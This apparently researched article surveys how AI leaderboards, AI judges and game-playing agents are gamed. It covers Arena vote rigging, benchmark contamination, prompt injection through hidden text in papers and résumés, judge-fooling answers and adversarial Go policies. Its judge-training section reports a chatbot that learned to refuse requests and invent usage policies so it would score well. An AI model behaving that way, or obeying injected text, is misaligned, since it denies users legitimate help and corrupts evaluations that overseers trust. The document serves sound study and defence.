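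Collecting new votes is a good way to correct for luck, because a copy that was lucky before release is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. The correction is weaker if Arena also counts the old votes. In 2025 it planned to require 2,000 new votes after release for developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. If it pooled those with 3,000 earlier votes, 60% of a lead gained by luck would remain. The rules also let developers choose the variant that best suits Arena's voters, and Arena still gives them conversation data from their private tests.

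Arena now also records all retired models in a public list. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score from an earlier mix of prompts, while active models continue to be tested on the new one. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44%, so a model that was strong in Russian or Korean would have been at a disadvantage if Arena had retired it early.

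### Rigging the vote

People can also vote dishonestly. The obvious method is to vote for a favourite model whenever it appears, but the site has about 190 models, so any given model takes part in only about 1% of battles. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that this method takes more than 10,000 battles to gain one place near the bottom of the ranking and more than 20,000 near the top.

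Min and colleagues found a much more efficient method, which also uses votes on other models. Suppose the target has mostly played against model B, and the rival just above it has mostly played against model C. Votes for B over C raise B's score relative to C's. The target's record against B hasn't changed, so its score rises with B's, and it may pass the rival even though neither took part in those battles. An attacker can also act more directly by voting against the rival whenever it appears. Because the formula fits all the scores together, almost any vote affects the target's score, and an attacker can choose the vote that helps it most.

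They tested this on about 1.7 million historical votes covering 129 models, adding their own votes to a copy of the records to avoid corrupting the live ranking. A few hundred rigged votes improved some models' rankings, but larger gains took more votes. With 20,000 rigged votes, the new method moved models up about ten places on average, compared with four for the obvious one. When the researchers kept the target out of every battle, the new method still moved it up five or six places.

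An attacker first has to work out which models wrote the anonymous answers. Min and colleagues trained a program to do this for 25 models, and its first guess was right about 79% of the time. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the attack's gain in rank by only about one place. The simulated attacks were less effective when the attacker couldn't recognise many of the models.

The simulation probably understates how efficient the obvious method would be for a new model from a large developer. It assumes that every model appears equally often, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some of Google's and OpenAI's models took part in up to 34% of a day's battles. Arena also tells developers the code names of their own private models, which could make rigging easier. Neither paper shows that a developer has rigged votes. On the live site, an attacker would have to get past bot detection and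 limits on votes from one internet address.

Checking votes after they arrive is less reliable. Suspending accounts that kept repeating the same choice removed 80% of the gain from one simple form of rigging, but an attacker can vary the votes. Min and colleagues also tried discarding every vote against a model that should have won at least 70% of the time, but their rigging method still moved the target model up by more than six places. This filter also discards honest votes for the model expected to lose. If a favourite really wins 75% of its battles, the filter deletes the other 25%, so the favourite appears to win every time.

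### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can be fragile even if nobody cheats. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a released set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing only two (about 0.003%) moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another.

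In both votes, the second-placed version unexpectedly lost, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The formula gives unexpected results more weight. If a model is expected to win 90% of its battles against an opponent, a loss lowers its score about nine times as much as a win raises it. This is reasonable when voters have judged carefully, but a careless click in an uneven battle can distort the scores more than one in a close battle.

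Huang and colleagues chose the two most influential votes to remove, and removing two at random would almost certainly not change the ranking. The two leaders were also versions of the same model with nearly equal scores, so treating them as tied would have made little difference to a reader. The finding is a good reason to ignore tiny gaps between neighbouring models, but it doesn't show that a model in 40th place might belong at the top.

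MT-bench, an older benchmark with 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, was much more stable. Changing its leader required removing 92 of its 3,355 human judgements (2.7%). However, it compared only six models, and wider gaps between them could also explain the stability. Removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in a basketball ranking, so this fragility isn't limited to AI.

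### Tuning a model to the voters

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick debuted in second place on Arena, which puzzled users because the model they could download didn't seem that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news report, explains that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". Arena's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the customised version's battles, added the public version to the ranking and tightened their rules.

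The votes for the special version may all have been honest. If Meta had released that version, its score would have accurately measured what Arena's visitors preferred. The score was misleading mainly because Meta released a different version. Arena now requires developers who want an early listing to confirm in writing that they will release the exact model tested, and it removes the model if the two differ.

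The rule can't prevent a developer from also tuning the released model to the preferences of Arena's voters, who are more likely than the general public to be programmers and who pose many puzzles. A company that wants an assistant for insurance claims learns little from a model's success with these users. Such tuning counts as gaming if the developer does it to raise the score and it fails to serve the goal. However, outsiders can rarely see the motive, and many customers may want a friendlier model.

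### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

Researchers call training on a test's own questions *contamination*. A model trained on the answers can repeat them without being able to solve similar problems. Contamination is often accidental, because developers collect training text from the internet, which includes public benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024, became the standard test of AI programming. A model gets one of 500 real problem reports from 12 public software projects and has to write a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to two problems that make each other worse.

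The first is that many of the tests were unfair. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function to have a name that the problem report never mentioned, and others checked for features the report didn't ask for. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had to rely on the reports alone might not have scored much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

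The second is contamination. OpenAI looked for signs of memorisation in its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each model could reproduce the original programmers' fix or specific details of the problem report for some tasks. Memorisation helps especially when a test is unfair, because the model can recall a requirement that the report leaves out. In one task, the hidden tests required a particular parameter, and GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes roughly when that parameter had appeared.

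GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They are worth about six percentage points, as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. This shows that contamination could have produced a gain as large as the reported progress. It doesn't prove that memorization produced the whole rise, since different models set the two records and some solutions may have been good guesses. OpenAI competes with the other two companies, but its evidence against its own model is at least as strong as its evidence against theirs.

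OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Scores on that part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, because the sound ones are only about 70% of the total. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. On others, a model may have guessed or remembered what an unfair test required.

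Coding scores remain useful, since a model that went from 23% to 80% almost certainly improved a great deal. The last few points are the least trustworthy, and they often determine which model a developer can call the best. *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page from the research group Epoch AI, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still reports scores on 484 of its tasks.

### Publishing results and limiting submissions

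*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that Arena publish the score of every variant tested, including those a developer withdraws. A reader who saw 27 scores between 1,380 and 1,420 would know not to rely on the highest alone. Developers would lose some secrecy about unreleased products. They could still tune a model to voters' tastes by testing variants on their own paid raters first, but they could no longer publish only their luckiest Arena score.

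The paper also recommends a strict limit on the number of variants, but the limit has to be very low to make much difference. With a standard error of 10 points, going from 27 identical copies to 10 reduces the expected excess from 20 points to 15, and even three copies give 8. Rescoring the chosen version using only new votes would remove the excess, no matter how many versions the developer had tried. Limits are more useful for stopping a few companies from collecting most of the data.

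### Hidden and renewed tests

Secret tests protect against contamination because developers can't train on questions they have never seen, but the tests have to remain secret while models take them. If a company tests a rival's model through the rival's servers, for instance, the rival receives every question. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could check SWE-bench Verified because its tasks were public, but only people with access to a secret test can spot its flaws.

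Regularly updated tests use questions written after the models finished training. LiveCodeBench dates its programming problems so that testers can compare models on recent ones only. New questions also make it harder for models to look up published solutions during a test. However, scores from different months aren't directly comparable, since the new questions may be harder, and someone has to keep writing them. Arena's users supply new prompts, but some questions repeat, so even a constantly changing test can be fairly predictable.

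### Audit trails

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that no leaderboard should publish a score without an audit trail. The trail would record who checked the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, and what the organisers did about leaks. If some tasks are cleaner than others, it would also include a separate score for the cleaner ones. He wants the same information about companies' internal benchmarks, such as one on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without disclosing how it chose or checked the tasks.

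The separate score for clean tasks is the most useful part, because a model that does much worse on them has probably memorised some of the others. Ganhotra cites research on two older coding benchmarks that found score gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the questions most and least similar to training data. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, since common kinds of question may also be easier.

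Audits are expensive because several engineers must check each problem. At least six reviewed each of the 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and five reviewed each suspicious task in its successor. Publishing a full audit can also spoil a test by revealing what its hidden checks look for. OpenAI published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders cannot recalculate old scores without the broken tasks. A reasonable compromise would be to let an independent auditor see the verdicts while a benchmark is in use and publish them when it is retired. Developers already disclose some problems in footnotes. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both noted signs of memorisation beside their own SWE-Bench Pro scores but continued to report the scores, so buyers may still remember the scores rather than the warnings.

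### The Ladder method

Each score on a secret test reveals a little about the correct answers, and a competitor can combine the information from hundreds of scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A competitor who knows none of the answers submits 500 sheets of random answers, keeps the roughly 250 that score above half, and then answers each question the way most of those sheets did. The combined sheet will get about 65% right.

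In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder method to prevent this. The leaderboard keeps showing a competitor's best reported score until a submission beats it by more than a fixed step. It then shows the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. If the step is one percentage point and the best reported score is 80%, a submission that scores 80.4% leaves the displayed score at 80%, while one that scores 81.3% raises it to 81%.

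Most of the random sheets would therefore leave the leaderboard unchanged, so the competitor would learn very little from them. Blum and Hardt prove that the possible error in the reported best score grows very slowly with the number of submissions, even if the competitor bases each one on earlier results. They also tested the method on real entries to a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and found that it remained useful for ranking them.

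The step has to be large enough to hide gains due to chance, so it also hides small real improvements. On a test with 1,000 questions, a model that scores 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a developer with a true gain of half a point would usually see no change. A larger test allows a smaller step. Competitors who open several accounts can also get more information than the method is meant to reveal, unless the organisers treat those accounts as one.

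The Ladder suits a fixed secret test with many submissions, as in a Kaggle contest. It fits Arena less well because Arena's scores change whenever people vote, including on other models, and new votes already provide a check on earlier luck. The method also doesn't help once the questions have leaked. A model that has memorised the answers to SWE-bench Verified would beat its old score by a wide margin, and the improvement would appear on the leaderboard.

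## Text written to sway an AI judge

AI judges grade essays and chat replies, and companies use similar models to screen job applications and recommend products. Anyone whose text these models read can try to get a better verdict without deserving it.

An AI judge receives its instructions, the question and the text it has to assess as one document, and only wording and layout show where each part ends. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection. An instruction inside a research paper can change the judge's verdict, and so can an answer that imitates the layout of the judge's form. People may not notice the injected text, because a PDF can contain white or microscopic text that software extracts but a reader can't see. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a plaintiff had hidden such text in US court filings.

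### Preferences that have little to do with quality

Text can also sway a judge without giving it any instructions, because AI judges consistently favour some features other than quality. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, found that a GPT-4 judge often favoured whichever of two answers it read first. Testers can correct for this by asking again with the order reversed. Judges may also favour long answers, so AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge, adjusts its results for length. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that were more likely to classify harmful text as harmless when it contained cheerful emojis.

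A judge might also give higher marks to its own prose, which would favour anyone who drafts with the same model. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, found no clear sign of this when three judges marked the same 1,000 tasks. Average pass rates ranged from 62.3% with GPT-5.4 as judge to 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second under the Gemini judge but fifth under Claude Opus 4.6. The result may not carry over to essays, where style can affect the verdict more.

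### A constant answer that won

Zheng and colleagues entered a program in three benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the judge. The program gave the same answer to every question. Their first attempts only assured the judge that the answer was excellent, and won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. An answer that imitated the format of the judge's prompt did far better. It contained a made-up question and two empty answers, which the judge mistook for the real ones. Because both answers were empty, the judge chose based on its preference for whichever answer comes first.

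This text won 76.8% of comparisons, and adding a prefix found by automated search raised the figure to 86.5%. The researchers ran the search on public questions from other sources, so keeping the benchmark's questions secret would not have stopped them.

| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
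| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

A person would have spotted the trick at once, and the researchers present it mainly as a proof of concept. It also exposed a flaw in AlpacaEval 2.0's adjustment for length, which is meant to prevent gaming. The constant answer won 76.9% of comparisons without the adjustment, which added almost ten points because the answer was short.

### Near-empty answers that pass as correct

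An AI judge can be fooled even when it only has to decide whether an answer matches a reference solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and wrote only a few words announcing a solution, which the judge kept marking as correct. A single punctuation mark was sometimes enough to be marked correct.

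They then tried ten such answers on a range of judges, using five sets of questions in mathematics and general reasoning. None contained a solution, so a judge made an error each time it marked one correct. The last column gives the error rate for the most successful answer on the question set where it worked best.

| Judge | Average error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
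| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average error on school mathematics from 87.6% to zero. A plausible explanation is that a judge shown the question solves it, then compares the reference with its own solution instead of the candidate's. Removing the question works best when the answers are short and definite. On one set of general reasoning questions, the error fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

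### A small model that fooled larger judges

Newer judges can be very accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.5 made no errors with a basic prompt, although DeepSeek V4 Pro made 44 errors instead of one when the prompt was long. But a judge's accuracy on existing answers poorly predicts what happens when a model trains against it.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as ground truth. They trained smaller judges to copy those scores, then trained chat models to earn high scores from the smaller judges. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. On existing answers, the two kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree.

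Chat models trained against the quick judges kept earning higher scores from them, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. When models were trained against the reasoning judges, their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too. The researchers then read the answers and found that an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request violated, and add an assessment approving of the refusal. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, still rated this model's answers above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on creative writing tasks, which placed it ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

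The researchers had seen models produce this kind of answer in early experiments and added a rule against it to the judges' instructions. Checking the results with a second AI judge didn't expose the problem either, because both OpenAI models had the same weakness.

### Instructions hidden in research papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 preprints (papers posted before formal review) contained hidden text telling AI tools to praise them. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. A co-author of one paper, at KAIST in South Korea, called the practice inappropriate and promised to withdraw the paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counted 18 such manuscripts that month. It points out that authors could add the text for review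 and remove it before publication, so public counts probably miss some cases.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML's organisers said that hiding text in a paper to get a favourable review is scientific misconduct, even if the reviewer was forbidden to use AI. Under its current *Peer-review Ethics* rules, ICML can reject offenders' papers and give their names to other conferences and journals.

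Papers with hidden instructions have continued to appear. Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, found one such instruction in a preprint's figure, in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. The journal version didn't contain it, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026). Another paper appeared in a biomechanics journal with its hidden text intact. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted it in November 2026 for breaching editorial policies.

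How well such tricks work depends heavily on the model. In one test in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), an attacker tried to get a paper accepted with false claims of authority, such as a forged change to a reviewer's score. This fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro in 47 of 60 attempts, GPT-5.4 in one and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. But Opus did worse than the other two in another test, where it gave away a secret in 38 of 60 attempts, compared with 14 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for Gemini.

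### Rewording a paper for the judge

Authors can sway an AI reviewer without hidden text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, had a language model rewrite only a paper's abstract, about 3.5% of its length, and keep the versions that an AI reviewer scored highest. They tried three kinds of rewriting on 80 papers that conferences had rejected. One kept the meaning, one wrote a new abstract from a summary, and one exaggerated the paper's claims.

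For about 38% of the papers, at least one rewrite produced a statistically significant rise in the score. Chance alone could produce this result for up to about 14% of papers, since each had three opportunities to pass a 5% test. Among the successes, scores out of ten rose by an average of 1.31 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. A rewrite took about five minutes and cost $1, and many also worked on models other than the one used to develop them.

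*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) raised AI reviewers' scores by 1.21 points by changing only how papers were presented. It also addresses the objection that a clearer paper may deserve a better review. Besides praising the writing, the reviewers repeated the papers' own claims about their importance and rated the scientific contribution more highly, although the science hadn't changed. Credit for clarity is reasonable, but the reviewers gave credit for evidence that the papers didn't contain.

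### Traps for reviewers

Conference organisers have used the same weakness to catch reviewers who rely on chatbots. For ICML 2026, they hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that this method detected 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. The organisers checked each case by hand, then deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule.

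The trap mainly catches people who give a chatbot the whole file and paste its answer into the form. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using a language model. The survey counted any use and reached only some of the reviewers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that most use went undetected.

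In the organisers' tests, most current models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Models are probably more likely to follow a request to include a harmless phrase than a demand for praise, so dishonest authors may succeed less often. If developers teach models to ignore hidden text, the organisers' trap will stop working too.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions. Sören Auer, a reviewer, told The Transmitter that he first rejected a paper because he blamed its authors for the hidden text (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. He argues that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers there overwhelmingly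 supported it.

Some authors say they hide text in their papers to catch reviewers who break the rules by using an LLM. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, reports that one author compared this to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, because nothing happens unless somebody breaks the rules. ICML's organisers compare it to bribing a reviewer, which is wrong even though reviewers aren't supposed to accept bribes.

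The bribery comparison fits better when the hidden text asks for praise. The conference wants an expert's judgement and uses the submitted review as a proxy for it. A reviewer who pastes in a chatbot's answer games the conference by getting credit for a review without doing the reading. An author who asks for praise also games it, by getting a higher score without writing a better paper. The reviewer's misconduct doesn't excuse the author's, which also harms other authors competing for the same places. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* rejects the claim that the 2025 prompts were traps, since they consistently served their authors' interests.

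Hidden text in a paper that only makes a chatbot use a telltale phrase in its review isn't gaming, because it doesn't raise the paper's score. ICML's organisers accept it. But an author who sets this trap on their own has a reason to report hostile AI-written reviews and not favourable ones. It is fairer for organisers to set the same trap in every paper, provided they tell reviewers not to blame the authors.

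### Hidden text in job applications

Job applicants also hide text in their résumés, but they rarely use it to give instructions. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden text meant to influence the screening in about 1% of them. More than 90% of these hidden passages contained no instructions, only material such as lists of skills or invented experience. The share of résumés with hidden text rose sharply in 2024 and has since fallen slightly, but the number of these résumés has kept growing because people send more applications. These figures don't show how many applicants got an interview because of the hidden text.

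An applicant who uses hidden text to list skills they have may only be trying to get past a crude keyword filter, though they could have listed those skills openly. Inventing skills is gaming, and it takes so little effort that it is hard to deter by raising the requirements.

hireEZ now uses two detectors from the study. One looks for text that is tiny or nearly the same colour as the page, then asks a language model whether somebody hid it on purpose. The other compares an image of the page with the text that software extracts from it. Neither can identify a lie in ordinary black type.

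### Web pages written for AI search

AI search tools combine retrieved web pages into one answer, so a company can gain customers by getting its pages into that answer. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues called this *generative engine optimisation* in a 2024 paper. According to the summary of that paper in *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), several kinds of change to a page made it more visible in controlled tests. Some changes also help readers, but *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of 45 studies, notes that helpful rewriting and manipulation both work by changing the text the tool reads.

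*SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether sellers could use such rewriting to promote flawed products. Across 600 cases and 22 kinds of manipulation, the largest increase in how often AI tools recommended those products was 83.2 percentage points. The tools had to use pages that the researchers supplied.

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial operation in China. They paid a company for two articles about a business that didn't exist, then used the names of the company's other clients to trace more accounts that posted in coordination. They analysed 1,985 accounts with 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. The accounts presented themselves as news outlets or experts, but on the video platform Bilibili they had a median of nine followers. Most of the lesser-known clients sold ordinary goods and services, including health products and financial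 services, where bad advice can do harm.

In October 2026 the researchers asked nine AI tools from China and the United States for recommendations in categories that the network targeted. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages they could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by accounts they had identified, while the higher one includes every page that named the client, some of which must be genuine coverage. Eight of the tools named the network's clients in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for leading brands in the same categories. The clients also had other publicity, so these figures don't show how much the articles helped.

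One case offers stronger evidence of influence. When asked to rank road bikes, Baidu's assistant Wenxin described the makers as one king and four queens in two of three attempts. The brand it called king was a client of the network, and 51 of the 98 references behind the answers had that brand or the king-and-queens ranking in their titles.

In March 2026, a national consumer-rights programme in China showed a service that took only days to get major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind. China's internet regulator then began a campaign against the misuse of AI and classed such malicious marketing as data poisoning. Its actions have targeted individual companies and articles. Tang and colleagues argue that platforms also need to look for coordinated accounts, because each article looks ordinary on its own.

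### Defences for AI judges

Separating instructions from content is a sensible first step, which *ResumeShield* (2026) proposes for job applications. The paper measures an attack by whether it changed the screening result, not just by whether hidden text was present. A developer can also give the judge an image of the page, so it sees roughly what a person would. These measures help against hidden text but do little about a reworded abstract or a paid article, which influence the judge through content it is supposed to read.

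Using several judges helps most when they make different mistakes. If a trick fools each of three judges 10% of the time, independently, it fools a majority only 2.8% of the time. If the same tricks fool all three, the majority is fooled 10% of the time, as often as a single judge. Zhao and colleagues had one model reason step by step and vote five times. This reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average error from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised that of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Judges from different companies would have disagreed about the forged reviewer's score, but many reworded abstracts worked on judges from different companies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes voting among judges as only partial protection.

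Retraining works very well against tricks that resemble the training examples. Zhao and colleagues took the opening sentences of 20,000 solutions, labelled them as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The smaller of the two judges they retrained on this data accepted near-empty answers only 0.1% of the time on average, even though its training included none of the ten phrases in the test. It still agreed with human markers as well as GPT-4o did. But there is little reason to expect a judge trained this way to recognise an invented usage policy. Developers would have to keep training new models against the judge, read what those models write, and add each new trick to the judge's training.

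Human checks are most useful when a person reads the original text before seeing the AI's verdict. Li and colleagues warn that an inflated AI review can move an editor from rejection towards acceptance, so a person who reads only the review is poorly placed to correct it. Reading every text in full takes a lot of work, and an organisation may be able to do it only for close decisions and a random sample of the rest. It also needs some assurance that the readers do the work themselves, since some ICML reviewers broke their promise to do so.

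## Customers and opponents who exploit AI agents

An AI agent takes many actions in a row, such as setting prices, buying goods or making moves in a game, whereas an AI judge reads a text and gives a verdict. The people and programs an agent deals with can watch how it behaves and adapt their own behavior to profit from it. For simple games, game theory has an exact measure of how much they can gain.

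### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

The *exploitability* of a fixed strategy is how much it loses, compared with optimal play, to an opponent who plays the best response to it. Let $u(b,s)$ be what an opponent wins per round, on average, by playing $b$ against strategy $s$, and let $v$ be what the opponent would win if both sides played optimally. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(s) = \max_{b}\, u(b,s) \;-\; v$$

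In rock-paper-scissors, where the loser pays the winner 1, $v$ is zero. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per round. Always playing rock would break even and always playing scissors would lose 0.1 per round, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.1.

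A player who picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability has an exploitability of zero, because wins and losses balance out on average whatever the opponent does. But this player also never profits from an opponent's mistakes, even if the opponent always plays rock.

The player who favours rock could go a long time without noticing the weakness, since an opponent who chooses randomly and equally among the three moves wouldn't exploit it. An opponent can also beat one strategy without playing well against others. Always playing paper exploits the player who favours rock, but it is a terrible strategy in general because it loses every round to scissors.

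### Why a shop has no such guarantee

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, has a strategy like the equal mix. With a third player, this protection can disappear. Suppose three people choose heads or tails at the same time, and anyone who differs from both of the others pays each of them 1. If all three toss fair coins, everyone breaks even on average and nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. But if two of them secretly share one coin toss, the third will differ from them half the time and lose 1 per round on average, whatever strategy the third uses.

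Reacting to other players also makes a game much harder to analyse. Manheim points out that two-player Texas Hold'em poker with limited betting is about as complex as a four-player game with no betting. Each bet reveals something about a player's cards, and a player may bet to deceive.

Trade isn't zero-sum either, because a sale can benefit both sides. A shopkeeper who refuses to sell anything can't lose money on a bad deal but won't earn anything. A rule against selling below cost still permits sales, but if an item cost $10 and a customer would pay $15, the rule doesn't determine the price. Customers also have more options than any list could cover. They can invent a company policy or forge a document, and a guarantee worked out for known moves doesn't apply to moves that weren't considered.

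### A weak player that beat a superhuman Go program

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so it has an unexploitable strategy. But the game has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, far too many for anyone to find that strategy or measure exactly how exploitable a program is. Researchers can instead train an opponent, called an *adversarial policy*, to beat one particular program. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on that program's exploitability.

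In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots to exploit their opponents in contests, including one in which a runner had to get past a blocker. The blocker often won by collapsing into an odd posture on the ground, and the runner fell over even though the blocker hadn't touched it. When the researchers hid the blocker's posture from the runner, the runner did much better. These robots were much less capable than people, and small changes in their movements could make them lose.

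*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on a much harder target, KataGo. KataGo was the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. It had learned by playing against itself, using computing power equivalent to more than 15,000 days on one high-end graphics processor.

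The researchers' adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When planning ahead, it could use the output of KataGo's neural network in any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't see the network's internal settings. A beginner would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so the adversary first played old, weak versions. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to stronger versions that also searched further ahead.

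A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory. KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed as well, and KataGo scored nothing for the territory containing those stones under the rules for computer Go, which were the same rules it had trained under. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo.

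The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and trained a second adversary against this version. This adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a setting that plays well above the level of the best humans. Even when KataGo examined about 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of games. Human experts learned to use the strategy without a computer's help, and it also worked against other Go programs.

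This adversary beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness, as always playing paper beats a player who favours rock. It isn't a stronger player overall, since amateurs can beat it. Self-play is a likely explanation for the weakness. If KataGo misjudges rings and trains against a copy of itself, neither side will exploit the error, so training does little to correct it. Manheim warned in 2019 that self-play can reinforce a system's errors in this way.

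### Three attempts to defend KataGo

A person can easily explain to a beginner how to avoid the ring trap, so a superhuman program should be able to learn this too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of teaching Go programs to avoid the trap.

KataGo's developers had already tried to counter the ring attack by starting a small share of practice games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions typical of it. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat it. One used a larger ring. Another exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating a position.

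For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The final version of KataGo beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. But it lost 90% of games to the last adversary, which used a slightly different ring, and still lost 42% when KataGo searched much further ahead. A separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions also beat it.

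| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions (December 2023 version) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary's ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separate adversary's ring | 512 | 81% |

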